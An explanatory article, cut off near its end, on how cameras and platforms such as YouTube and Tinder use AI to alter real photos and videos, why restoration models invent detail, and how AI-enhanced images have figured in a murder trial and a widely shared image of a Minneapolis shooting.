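# When AI Editing Tools Should Preserve or Change Authentic Photos and Video

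## How a real photo or video gets changed between camera and viewer

Software changes every digital photo and video several times between the camera's sensor and the viewer. For most of the history of digital photography, these changes were either technical adjustments (brightness, colour, file size) or retouching by a person. AI models now do both in phones, in editing apps and on social platforms' servers, and they sometimes change how a real person looks without anyone asking for it.

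Authentic media are photos, videos and sound recordings that began as a capture of a real scene or person, which excludes pictures a model makes from a written prompt alone. An edit to authentic media can be a correction, which removes a technical fault without changing what the recording shows, or an alteration, which changes what the recording shows, including a person's looks. Most disputes about such edits are over which ones a system should make, with whose permission, how to disclose them, and who gets to check.

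### The parties to one portrait

Suppose a woman takes a photo and a short video of her two brothers at a family reunion and posts both. She is the uploader, the person who posts a file or gives it to a tool. Her brothers are the depicted persons, a term that covers anyone recognisable in a recording, whether or not they know it exists. The relatives and strangers who see the post are viewers. The platform hosts the post, and the tool maker built the camera software or editing app. One company can be both a platform and a tool maker. Google, for example, owns YouTube and makes Pixel phones.

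Now suppose the older brother frowned in every frame where the younger one looked good. Google's Pixel 10 phones have a feature for this called Auto Best Take. According to *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10* (Thompson, 2025), the phone analyses up to 150 frames of a group shot and builds a composite if no single frame flatters everyone. The uploader gets the picture she wanted, Google gets a good advertisement for its camera, and the platform gets a post that people linger on. A few hundred people see the older brother smiling, though he was annoyed that afternoon. Nobody has exactly lied, because the smile is his own from another moment, but an aunt who missed the reunion concludes that the two have made up.

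Koskie (2025), in *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, describes how the Australian broadcaster Nine News published an AI-modified photo of Georgie Purcell, a state politician. The edited photo exposed her midriff, which her clothes covered in the original. Nine did not tell its viewers about the edit.

### Inside the camera

A camera sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a single red, green or blue filter. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes how the camera's chip processes the readings. The chip subtracts the small signal that the sensor gives even in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the corners, where less light arrives. It then uses the surrounding pixels to estimate the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the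 colour values in an ordinary photo are therefore estimates.

Several of the later steps are matters of taste. For white balance, the chip estimates the colour of the light in the scene and divides each colour channel by it. Lookup tables then shift the colours towards the manufacturer's preferred look, sometimes with a separate adjustment for skin tones. Delbracio and colleagues report that teams of "golden eye" experts often tune these tables, and that manufacturers may sell the same camera with slightly more vivid settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. The colour of the older brother's skin in the photo therefore already depends on how the manufacturer tuned the camera. Tone mapping reduces as many as 16,384 brightness levels to as few as 256, and noise reduction smooths away grain, along with some fine detail if the maker sets it too high.

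Most phones also merge several exposures taken a fraction of a second apart, so a typical phone portrait is already a blend of moments. Google's HDR+ method takes two to eight deliberately dark frames, picks one close to the shutter press as the reference, and aligns the others to it tile by tile. If an aligned tile differs from the reference by much more than noise would explain, usually because something moved, the output stays close to the reference. In a perfectly still scene, averaging eight frames cuts noise to roughly a third, because noise falls with the square root of the number of frames.

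All of this is arithmetic on measured light, whereas generative models in the camera can add detail that the lens never resolved. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Toronto and Samsung, describes most of these additions as benign, such as crisper edges and extra texture. Its examples also include a licence plate on which the letters R and M came out as A and N, and a face whose gaze, mouth and teeth changed. The risk grows with the zoom factor. According to Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away*, the Pixel 11 Pro zooms to 120x, and past 30x it uses generative AI to rebuild the image with new pixels. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* recommended the previous model's version for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks, and did not list faces.

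The tool maker makes nearly all the decisions about this stage long before the photo is taken, while the photographer chooses a mode and a zoom level. Only she sees the picture before it is public, and she usually sees just the finished version, with nothing to compare it to. To address this, Masud and colleagues propose that the camera store about 180 kilobytes of extra data in the file, so that anyone could closely reconstruct the image as it was before the generative step.

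Even an attentive owner can be unable to tell whether a phone has combined several shots into one photo. Android Authority's *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused* describes a reviewer's months of trying to trigger Auto Best Take. The reviewer occasionally found an extra photo that did not quite match either of the two just taken. The phone's record listed it as a plain camera shot with no edits, and the reviewer could not find out whether that was correct or the record had missed a composite.

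### Why "unprocessed" cannot be the test

Even a photo straight from the camera has been processed. The sensor's raw frame is a mosaic with one colour value per pixel, in colours specific to that sensor, and turning it into a picture takes most of the steps above. A rule for which photos count as authentic therefore has to specify which processing is allowed.

The closest thing to an exception is Apple's Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro feature that cryptographically signs the sensor's data. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the sensor has to restart in a dedicated mode and that the signing happens immediately after capture. Gregory's *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) traces the demand for such features back about fifteen years, when people were dismissing real footage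 from Syria as fake. The feature looks valuable for evidence of that kind, but using it to define authenticity would exclude nearly every family photo.

Masud and colleagues use "authentic" for the image just before the generative module processes it. This definition works for engineers, who know which module ran, but for few other people. Apple's camera chief, Jon McCormack, defines a photograph by the event it records. "A photograph is of something that actually happened," he says in *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*. Rival phone makers have used looser definitions. MacStories' *Apple's Definition of a "Photo"* summarizes Samsung's position as "nothing is real" and Google's as everyone having their own memories.

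Defining authentic media as any recording that began as a capture avoids having to set a limit on processing. But the term then describes only where a file came from, so it doesn't indicate how faithful the file still is. The reunion composite counts as authentic media even though it contains an alteration, since the two brothers never smiled together. Some industry metadata already works this way. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, reports that the Pixel 10 tags the photos its camera takes as "computational capture" and gives a separate tag to those edited with its generative tools.

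### What the uploader does, and with what

The woman may edit the picture herself before posting it. The tools available to her differ mainly in who starts the change and how well she can predict the result.

- **Automatic processing** runs without a request. The camera steps above belong here, and so does everything a platform does to a file by default.
- **Filters** are ready-made effects that a user switches on, such as skin smoothing.
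- **Image-editing models** take an image and a written instruction and return a changed image. In Google Photos, to use Thompson's example, a user can ask it to "remove the tree behind our heads".

A filter becomes automatic processing when it is turned on by default. Google's *More controls and transparency for your selfies* describes the company's 2020 design guidelines, which say that face retouching should stay off until the user turns it on and be clearly indicated while it runs. A year later, Koskie notes, some TikTok users on Android found a beauty filter on their posts that they had never chosen.

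Users give up more control with an editing model, because a short instruction leaves most of the picture unspecified. Apple has responded by building in limits. Its iOS 27 software adds a tool called Extend, which invents scenery beyond the edges of a photo. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* reports that another new tool simulates a different camera position. According to McCormack, the generated pixels stay in the background and don't alter the main subject's face, Extend can expand a photo only once and by 25 percent, and the eraser tool will not remove the primary subject. These limits seem sensible for a family album, but they apply only to Apple's own Photos app, and other apps on the same phone will make the edits it blocks.

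The uploader has the most say at this stage. She decides, sees the result first, and can undo it. Her brothers see nothing unless she shows them, though asking them would be easier now than later.

### Upload, compression and resizing

Once she taps "post", the platform processes the photo. Samsung's *Poor picture quality when sharing pictures to Instagram* explains that Instagram compresses photos and shrinks them to at most 1,080 pixels wide. An upright 12-megapixel photo is about 3,000 pixels wide, so only around one pixel in eight remains. Freckles and fine lines are among the first details lost.

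Video goes through more processing than photos. Meta (2023) describes converting each upload to Facebook or Instagram into multiple streams to suit different devices. YouTube makes a low-quality version available first and adds better ones later, which can take four hours for an hour of 4K footage, according to Google's *Low video quality after upload*. An uploader who checks her clip straight after posting may therefore see a version that few viewers will see. Google's *Troubleshoot audio or video issues with uploads on YouTube* suggests uploading a video as unlisted and making it public once all the versions are ready. An uploader who knows to do this can check the processed video before making it public, but she still can't control how compression changes a face.

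### Enhancement and display

A platform may try to add detail to a photo or video, either because it discarded some earlier or because the file it received never had much. Platforms call this enhancement, a word that covers both corrections and alterations. The main technique is super-resolution, or upscaling, which estimates a larger, more detailed image from a smaller one.

YouTube's *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* announced automatic AI upscaling for videos uploaded below 1080p, the usual high-definition size, with 4K as the goal. YouTube keeps the original file, lets creators opt out, and lets viewers choose the original resolution. These are real safeguards, and they came after YouTube had sharpened and denoised some creators' videos without telling them. Such a change is a silent edit, which is one the uploader did not request or hear about beforehand. An opt-out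 helps only uploaders who know about it, and the brothers in the clip cannot opt out.

Meta engineers Jiao, Cai and Dong (2025) explain in *How Meta Deployed Super Resolution at Scale to Transform Video Quality* that Meta can enhance a video on its servers when it arrives, or on the viewer's device during playback. Meta stores the enhanced video as another variant of the same upload and controls which variant people receive. The only production use they name is Restyle, a tool people use to deliberately transform their own clips, so the article is better evidence of what Meta can do to ordinary uploads than of what it does. They say the aim is to preserve the creator's intent. To choose among models, Meta showed raters the processed videos side by side and asked for quality scores, a preference and any visible flaws. A model that made a face more attractive but less like the real person could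 do well on this test.

The last change happens during playback, when the viewer's phone may upscale each frame. At 30 frames a second, the phone has 33 milliseconds per frame, and decoding can take 20 of them. Meta's *On-Device Video Playback Upsampling* reports that the company's upscaling model and Apple's built-in one each took under 10 milliseconds in benchmarks on iPhone and Samsung devices. Meta's system uses AI models on powerful phones and simpler formulas on weak ones, so two people watching the same clip may see slightly different faces. The platform and the phone's maker decide how to upscale the video, and nobody can inspect the result in advance because the phone generates it during playback.

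### Marks, labels and provenance records

The aunt cannot tell by looking at the portrait which of these things happened to it. She has to rely on information attached to the file or shown next to it.

A mark is a machine-readable sign, in the file or attached to it, that AI generated or altered the content. One example is SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which McCormack said Apple would add to photos that its generative tools have changed. A label is a visible or audible notice of the same thing, such as the line that now appears directly below the player on long YouTube videos, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. A provenance record is a signed history of where a file came from and what was done to it.

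The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see it under the name Content Credentials. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reports that the Pixel 10 attaches a record to every JPEG photo its camera takes. Google Photos displays the record's contents under the heading "How this was made".

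Any of them can exist without the others. A creator who ticks YouTube's disclosure box produces a label with no record behind it, and a complete record doesn't help viewers if the platform never displays it. The law has so far concentrated on labels. The European Union's AI Act has required clear ones on deepfakes since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A label's prominence also depends on how large the platform thinks the change was. YouTube puts labels below the player only for photorealistic content that AI generated or "meaningfully" altered, and puts the notice for slightly altered content in the expanded description. The notice of YouTube's own upscaling is in the player's settings menu.

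## Edits that platforms made without asking

Silent edits are hard to document because someone has to notice a small change in a file they thought was finished, and then the platform has to admit to it. Two cases involving real people's faces are fairly well documented in public: YouTube's processing of Shorts, its vertical clips, in 2025, and Tinder's Photo Enhance tool in 2026. Neither was entirely new. Koskie compares YouTube's edits to decades of magazine airbrushing and to TikTok's unrequested beauty filter of 2021.

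### YouTube Shorts, 2025

Viewers were the first to notice YouTube's changes to Shorts. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025), as early as June 2025 they saw faces and hair that looked too clean and neat to be real, and they asked whether YouTube was running AI on the clips after upload. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* points to a Reddit thread from around the same time in which many users described the same look. These viewers had only the processed clip, so they could suspect an edit but couldn't compare it with the original.

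The people in the clips could notice changes because they knew what they looked like. Rick Beato, a musician with a popular channel, saw something odd in a Short taken from his interview with the Pearl Jam guitarist Mike McCready, and at first wondered whether he was imagining it. In *YouTube Caught AI Enhancing Shorts Without Creator Consent, Promises Opt-Out After Backlash*, Adler quotes Beato telling the BBC that his hair looked strange and that the closer he looked, "it almost seemed like I was wearing makeup".

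Rhett Shull, another musician, talked to Beato and then checked his own channel. He had posted the same clip to YouTube and Instagram, so he could compare the two versions. On 15 August he published the comparison to his nearly 750,000 subscribers. The differences he pointed out were mostly in small details, such as the strings and pickup of his guitar, the wrinkles and logo on his shirt, and his hair. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) reports that he also saw "an oil painting effect" on his face. In a post quoted by RedShark News, he compared the look to a cheap deepfake.

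Other people described similar but not identical effects. PetaPixel's summary of the BBC's reporting mentions sharper creases in clothes, skin that could look smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped. Creators and viewers also named the channels Vlogbrothers and Rhett & Link. Shull said if he had come across the Rhett & Link clip while scrolling, he would have assumed they were using AI to generate their show.

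Shull's comparison does not by itself show which version differs from the original, because Instagram compresses video too. But compression tends to blur fine detail and doesn't usually sharpen creases. YouTube soon removed most of the remaining doubt.

On 20 August a user on X asked Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, whether the company was upscaling Shorts with AI. "No GenAI, no upscaling," Ritchie replied. He said YouTube was experimenting on select Shorts with "traditional machine learning technology" to unblur, denoise and improve clarity, much as a phone does when it records. The company's support account repeated the explanation, and a spokeswoman, Allison Toh, told The Atlantic that the enhancements did not use generative AI. YouTube has therefore confirmed the processing and its purpose, but the evidence for the warped ears and the makeup look still comes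 from what creators and viewers saw.

### The argument over "traditional machine learning"

Ritchie later said that people usually reserve "GenAI" for newer methods, such as large language models and transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. Samuel Woolley, the disinformation studies chair at the University of Pittsburgh, told the BBC that machine learning is a subfield of AI and that the company chose the term "machine learning" to obscure this.

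Woolley is right about the vocabulary, but Ritchie had denied using *generative* AI, which is a narrower claim and may well be true. Ritchie's distinction concerns the type of network used, though, while the creators were complaining about the resulting picture. An older type of network trained to sharpen blurry footage can also add detail that the camera never recorded, so even if Beato knew that no transformer was used, he still could not tell whether the hair on screen was his.

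YouTube's claim of "no upscaling" was a more specific denial, since the process it described cleaned up a clip without enlarging it. Shull had called the process "some kind of AI upscaling system", and Android Authority's *Notice a weird beauty filter on Shorts?* (2025) kept using the word "upscaling" after YouTube had rejected it. Tubefilter argued that the terms didn't matter, because viewers who think a clip looks like AI will trust its maker less whatever software was used.

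Woolley also objected to the comparison with phones, saying that phone owners can decide which features to turn on, whereas YouTube was changing creators' work and distributing it to the public without their consent. This slightly overstates phone owners' control, since they can't turn off much of the processing. But they can look at the result before posting it, and Shull couldn't do that with YouTube's version.

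Android Authority reported that, as of 26 August, YouTube had not notified the affected creators or given them a way to turn the processing off. Koskie notes that viewers had not heard about it either. According to TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning*, Ritchie wrote on X around the same time that the company had listened to creators' feedback and was building an opt-out, but he gave no date for it.

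### Whether the opt-out arrived

YouTube added an opt-out, though it may not do everything the creators wanted. YouTube's help page *Video & audio quality enhancements* describes two boxes in the advanced channel settings, one for picture and one for sound, that a creator can untick to stop automatic changes. Manual do Usuário's *How to disable AI “improvements” in YouTube videos*, a short blog post written a few months after the first complaints, gives the same instructions and notes that what had looked like a test was now official.

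Creators can reach the switch only in YouTube Studio on a computer, which is awkward for people who film, edit and post from a phone. It applies to future uploads but not to existing videos or ads, and viewers' accessibility settings may override it.

The switch probably covers the processing that Beato and Shull complained about, because the help page lists changes to brightness, colour, clarity and sharpness, and the Shorts experiment was meant to improve clarity, among other things. But the page never mentions Shorts. In *Youtube now modifies creator videos with AI*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one user said that creators could turn the enhancements off but doubted that it would work, and another understood the opt-out to cover only the upscaling of ordinary videos. These are guesses by people outside the company. A creator could find out more by posting the same clip before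 and after unticking the box, though one unchanged pair would prove little because YouTube does not enhance every video.

YouTube announced Super resolution, which automatically upscales low-resolution videos, in late October 2025. Slashdot's *YouTube Plans Automatic Upscaling for Low-Res Videos* reports that it applies to uploads between 240p and 720p, except videos their creators have already remastered to 1080p. YouTube handled this launch much better than the Shorts experiment because it told people in advance and promised to leave the originals intact.

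The opt-out is again the weak point. In the version of the announcement on Google's blog, YouTube said the feature enhances "older videos" and that creators could always opt out. But according to its help page, the channel setting has no effect on videos already uploaded. A creator with ten years of 480p footage would therefore need another control to protect it, and the help page doesn't describe one.

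YouTube viewers can turn off Super resolution and Stable volume, which evens out loud and quiet passages. The help page lists no equivalent setting for changes to colour or sharpness. YouTube also warns that if a creator opts out, viewers may be unable to use these features at all.

### Tinder's Photo Enhance, 2026

Tinder announced Photo Enhance on 12 March 2026 in a long list of AI features. Gizmodo's *Tinder’s Solution to Dating App Burnout Is More AI* reported that the tool would help people edit their profile photos and that tests would begin within weeks in parts of the United States. Few people paid attention to Photo Enhance, which sounded minor compared with a more alarming feature on the list, a scan of users' camera rolls. Tinder made the scan opt-in but turned on Photo Enhance without asking users.

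According to Tinder's help page, the software looks for technical problems in profile photos that show a face and automatically enhances the ones that qualify. The user then gets a notification and can compare the two versions with a slider. An "Enhance" button on the photo restores the original at any time. Tinder calls the new version a "suggestion", although it stays in place until the user rejects it.

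According to the same page, Tinder did not design the tool to apply cosmetic effects, add or remove people or objects, or change facial features or skin tone. An automatic check is meant to confirm that the person in the enhanced photo "still looks like you".

Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* describes how Jeni Rubin opened Tinder after a month away, found a notification about the AI tool, and saw an edited photo that did not look like her. "Those are not my teeth," she said in a television interview. When she posted about it on TikTok, other people replied that the same thing had happened to them, or that other dating apps had similarly strange AI features.

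Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* describes a similar surprise in Australia before the pause. Its writer found that one of their own profile photos now showed waxy skin and an oddly swollen eyelid. A button beneath the photo, marked "Enhanced", was already switched on. The other photos on the profile were unchanged. The writer would have taken such a photo on anyone else's profile for a fake and swiped left, which is a real disadvantage on an app where people judge each other by photos in a second or two.

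*When AI tries to improve us* collects further complaints: teeth added to closed-mouth smiles, lighter skin, missing freckles, smoother complexions, and altered hairlines. These are users' reports, and nobody has measured how often each problem occurred. Brightening a photo cannot add teeth to a closed mouth, so if those reports are accurate, the software must have been generating new parts of the face. Lighter skin is easier to explain, since brightening a dim photo also lightens the skin in it. Tinder was promising to adjust exposure without changing the appearance of skin tone, which was impossible on some photos.

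The likeness check evidently did not stop these edits. A check like this can pass a face with the wrong teeth if it only tests whether the two pictures show the same person.

Tinder defended the rollout by saying that, in internal testing, more than 90 percent of users who received an enhanced photo kept it and fewer than 0.5 percent flagged it as inaccurate. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because users who did nothing kept the photo. Tinder may have counted Rubin as keeping hers during the month she was away. The second figure may have a similar problem. According to the help page, users can give feedback when they turn an enhancement off. If Tinder's count of inaccurate photos comes from that step, it omits users who never noticed the edit and those who reverted it without giving feedback.

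Even if the company's figures are accurate, many users could have been unhappy. Among 100,000 users with enhanced photos, nearly 10,000 could have rejected the new version and nearly 500 could have reported it as inaccurate. The company also said the tool had affected only a small number of users, but the published accounts of its reply include no total.

Tinder paused Photo Enhance in 13 US states in late July, about four and a half months after announcing it, while the company reviewed the automated edits and worked on its safeguards. It is unclear whether the pause also applied to users in Australia. Global Dating Insights expected a short break, perhaps to change how users opt in, but there was no sign of a relaunch by early December 2026.

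### Product images on Amazon and Reddit

In the same week as Tinder's pause, sellers and advertisers were complaining about AI pictures of their products. Creative Bloq's *From Tinder and Reddit to Amazon, unwanted AI images* describes an independent game developer who bought advertising on Reddit for the first time and uploaded gameplay screenshots. Reddit used them to generate fake screenshots. As far as the developer could tell, Reddit did not add these to the advertisement automatically, but one careless click on "add all" would have added them.

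Some Amazon sellers said that AI-generated images had appeared in their listings automatically. One asked how to opt out because the pictures did not show what the product really looked like. Amazon had also just announced a separate feature that does not change sellers' listings. It responds to shoppers' searches with AI-generated images of products to help them narrow down the real ones.

The evidence here is thinner than for YouTube or Tinder because both complaints come from users' posts, and Creative Bloq includes no reply from either company. They are also borderline cases of editing, since the companies made new pictures from what people had uploaded, and a game screenshot was never a recording of a real scene. But a buyer who sees an invented picture of a real product can be misled much as Tinder's users were. Uber Eats had already added generated pictures to restaurants' menus in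 2023, showing a New York pizzeria's margheritas as pastry tarts.

### How the cases differ

| Case | What changed | Default | Notice to the uploader | Way back | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts, 2025 | Blur, noise and clarity. Users also reported smoothed skin and warped ears | On for selected Shorts | None | None at first | Confirmed the experiment, then promised an opt-out |
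| YouTube Super resolution, from October 2025 | Resolution of uploads from 240p to 720p | On | Public announcement | YouTube keeps the original and viewers can select it | Offers a channel opt-out for future uploads |
| Tinder Photo Enhance, 2026 | Sharpness and lighting. Users also reported new teeth and lighter skin | On for eligible profile photos | Notification after the edit was live | Button restores the original | Paused the tool in 13 US states |
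| Amazon listings, 2026 (sellers' reports only) | AI images added to listings | On | Unclear | Unclear | No reported reply |
| Reddit ads, 2026 (one advertiser's report) | New images generated from uploads | Generated automatically, added only by the advertiser | Shown during set-up | Advertiser can leave them out | No reported reply |

Most of these systems edited uploads first and left the uploader to object. Creative Bloq plausibly suggests that companies prefer to make new features opt-out because people rarely turn on features they didn't ask for. On Tinder, a blurry photo gets fewer matches, and a user with few matches may leave, so the company gains from improving the photo regardless of what its owner thinks. The problem with this reasoning is that the people who could lose the most from a bad edit are often the last to find out about it.

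The remedies also work at different times. Tinder's button repaired the photo immediately but could not undo swipes by people who had already seen the altered face. YouTube's channel switch protects future uploads but does not repair earlier ones. Reddit's design comes closest to avoiding both problems, because the advertiser sees the generated pictures before the public does. The developer still objected that Reddit had fed their artwork into an AI system without clear consent, but that complaint did not depend on a false screenshot appearing in public.

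Tinder already had a slider that showed the original and enhanced photos side by side, and Rubin saw that the teeth were wrong as soon as she looked. If Tinder had shown her this comparison before publishing the enhanced version, she could have refused it before it replaced her own photo.

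## Why AI restoration invents detail

Restoration software can give a person the wrong teeth even when it works as intended. A blurred or shrunken photo often doesn't contain enough information to determine what the teeth looked like, so a program that has to produce a sharp picture must invent them.

Engineers treat restoration as an inverse problem, which means working back from an effect to its cause. They write

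y = D(x) + noise

where x is the original in full detail, D is whatever degraded it (blur, shrinking, compression), and y is the file that remains. The software receives y and estimates x. But many different originals would have produced the same y, and y alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Super-resolution by four times in each direction turns one pixel into sixteen. If a platform shrank a photo by averaging every block of sixteen pixels into one, a resulting pixel with a brightness of 100 could have come from an even grey block, with all sixteen pixels at 100. It could also have come from a block with eight pixels at 50 and eight at 150, in any of 12,870 arrangements, including stripes, a checkerboard and a clean edge. Neighbouring pixels narrow the choice, since an edge usually continues from one block into the next. Still, the upscaler has only one measured value for every sixteen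 it outputs, so it estimates most of the picture from patterns in its training data.

More measurements would help. A phone that merges a burst of frames, each shifted slightly by the movement of the user's hand, has several numbers per block, but a platform that receives one small photo has no other frames to use.

Researchers call this kind of false detail hallucination, and a better model cannot fully prevent it. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) proved that a method will insert some small false details if its outputs fit the input and it commits to a narrow enough range of answers. They also proved that if a method's outputs are realistic and fit the input, it cannot invent anything larger than the biggest difference between two plausible originals that could have produced the same file. For a badly degraded face, this limit can still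 allow large errors, because very different faces can shrink to the same few pixels.

### The price of a sharp picture

Suppose a hidden pixel value is equally likely to be 50 or 150, based on the information in the file. Software that fills in 100 is always off by 50, so its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the truth, is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Across a whole photo, such in-between values look like blur.

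Software that picks 50 or 150 at random produces a sharp-looking picture because it uses only values that a real photo could have had there. It is exactly right half the time and off by 100 the other half, for a squared error of 10,000. Its average squared error is therefore 5,000, twice that of the blurrier picture.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a general version of this in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. They define distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the original, and perceptual quality as how hard it is to tell a method's outputs from real images, whether or not they match the originals. Once a method is as good as the lost information allows, it can improve on one of these only by getting worse on the other. The proof covers every measure of distortion, so replacing the crude error measures that some researchers had blamed would not remove the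 conflict, though it tends to be milder for measures that track an image's meaning.

They also proved that perfect realism requires at most double the smallest possible squared error. The two-value example reaches this maximum. The true value and the random pick each lie 50 from the average, and because they are independent, the squared error between them averages 2,500 plus 2,500, or 5,000, compared with 2,500 for choosing the average. The increase is often smaller when the file gives some hint of the answer.

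Software can also accept some error in exchange for some realism. A 2021 formula, restated in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), gives the lowest possible error for each degree of realism. In the example, choosing 75 or 125 at random closes half the gap between the blurred answer and the realistic ones, and raises the error from 2,500 to 3,125. Closing the other half adds another 1,875, so the error rises faster as the result approaches full realism.

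A poor method can produce a picture that is both blurry and wrong, so a blurry picture is not always more accurate than a sharp one. But the trade-off shows up in practice. *VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compared six generative upscalers with bicubic interpolation, an old formula that blends nearby pixels. On one standard set of test photos, the generative upscalers had roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times bicubic's squared error, but they scored between 65 and 70 on an automatic rating of visual quality, while bicubic scored 26. The least accurate upscaler apparently lost more accuracy than realism required, since its error was more than double bicubic's.

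Blur has the advantage of showing viewers where information is missing. Google put generative zoom on its phones in 2025. That same year, *Hallucination Score*, by researchers at Samsung and the University of Waterloo, warned that generative upscalers could not yet be trusted for phone zoom because they could change text or turn a face into someone else's.

### Where the missing detail comes from

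In 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that turned tiny portraits into sharp ones. It searched the faces a generative model could produce for one that matched the input when shrunk. When a user gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, it produced a sharp image of a white man.

PULSE had worked as designed, because the white man's face, when shrunk, had nearly the same pixels as Obama's. The generative model had learned from Flickr photos, in which white faces were common, and researchers argued publicly over how much those photos were to blame for the result. How a program chooses among possible faces can make such an imbalance worse. If 80 percent of the training faces that fit a blurred photo are white, a program that always picks the most likely type will return a white face every time. Blau and Michaeli demonstrated a similar effect with noisy pictures of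 handwritten digits. They mixed in one blank image for every ten digits, and a program that always chose the most probable image returned more blanks as the noise increased. PULSE's search worked differently, so this may not be what happened to Obama's photo. Its makers stressed that the faces it produced were imaginary and could not identify anyone.

The Samsung Moon photos of 2023 are a milder example. A Reddit user shrank and blurred a picture of the Moon until its fine detail was gone, displayed it on a monitor, and photographed it from across a dark room with a Samsung phone. The photo showed craters that were not on the screen. Samsung said that its camera recognised the Moon and used a deep-learning model to enhance the detail, and denied pasting in a stored image.

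The added craters may well have been closer to the real Moon than the blur was, since the same side of the Moon always faces Earth and the model was trained on many pictures of it. But the model probably wasn't trained on any pictures of the older brother at the reunion, so it has to fill in his skin and teeth from pictures of other people.

YouTube said it had not used a generative model on Shorts, but software can also substitute content without one. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine and found that three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres in the scan. To save space, the scanner's compression software stored similar-looking patches of the page once and reused them, so it had copied one room's number into the other two in crisp digits. Xerox at first blamed a low-quality setting, then found the fault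 could also occur at higher ones and issued a fix.

### Enhanced video in court

*State of Washington v. Puloka* was a triple-murder case over a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten blurry seconds of it on an iPhone. In March 2024 the court refused to let the defence show the jury a version that its expert had processed with Adobe software and Topaz Video AI, a commercial upscaling program.

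According to *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the prosecution's forensic video analyst objected that the enhanced version had 16 times as many pixels as the original, contained information that was not in the source, and changed shapes and colours. The defence expert, a filmmaker, admitted that he did not know what videos the model was trained on or whether it used generative AI.

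Washington courts apply the Frye test, under which a new scientific technique needs general acceptance in the relevant scientific community. The judge defined that community as forensic video analysts, excluding video producers. The analysts had not reviewed the program, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also ruled that the enhanced video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that arguing over how the model worked would have led to a trial within the trial.

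The pixel count is probably the weakest objection, though it sounds the most damning. Forensic analysts accept bicubic interpolation, which also creates about fifteen of every sixteen pixels when it enlarges a video this much. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, an article for defence lawyers, Resch explains how the two methods differ. Bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from recorded ones with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat it and get the same result. An AI upscaler draws on other footage and may produce a different result when run again.

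The jury saw only the original video and convicted Puloka in May 2024. Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence. But this was one trial court's ruling on a poorly supported request, since the defence had no validation tests and its expert could not explain the program. A request with better evidence might succeed. The law professor Ryan Calo was more sceptical. He told KING 5, for *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, that nobody could feel comfortable that such a process showed what had happened. Topaz Labs itself strongly advised against using its AI for forensic or legal purposes.

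### An enhanced still in the news

In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Bystanders' videos were genuine but grainy. Someone ran a frame from one through an AI enhancer, and the result spread as a photograph of the shooting. Roley's *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* quotes a Facebook caption that said, "It's on video and here is a freeze frame."

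Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the picture with the footage. The general shapes matched, but in the picture a kneeling agent had no head or hands, the sole of a man's boot looked like a jagged rock, and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. According to NBC News' *AI-altered photos and videos of Minneapolis shootings blur reality*, the picture drew more than 9 million views on X, although other users added a note that AI had enhanced it. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor.

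The false details mattered because officials disagreed about a gun. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem reportedly said that Pretti had been "brandishing" one, while local authorities said that agents shot him after taking his legally registered firearm. A viewer trying to settle this from a picture would look at people's hands and what was in them, where the footage was blurred and the enhancer had to invent detail.

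A careful viewer can at least see that a head is missing. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes such visible artifacts from false details that look reasonable until someone compares them with the original. A portrait of Pretti had the less obvious kind of error. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) reports that the cable channel MS NOW broadcast an AI-enhanced version of his official photo in which his shoulders looked broader. The channel said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it had been edited.

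Resch lists signs of AI enhancement that lawyers can look for, including waxy skin with an "oil painting" look, tattoos that change shape between frames, and white teeth in a mouth that was closed. Shull described the waxy skin in his YouTube clip, and Tinder users reported the added teeth. But Resch warns that a video without these signs may still have been enhanced with AI.

### Measuring invented detail against the original

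A developer can test an upscaler by shrinking a sharp photo, restoring it and comparing the result with the original. But the usual measures for this comparison add up differences in pixels or visual features over the whole image, and they are poor at detecting false content.
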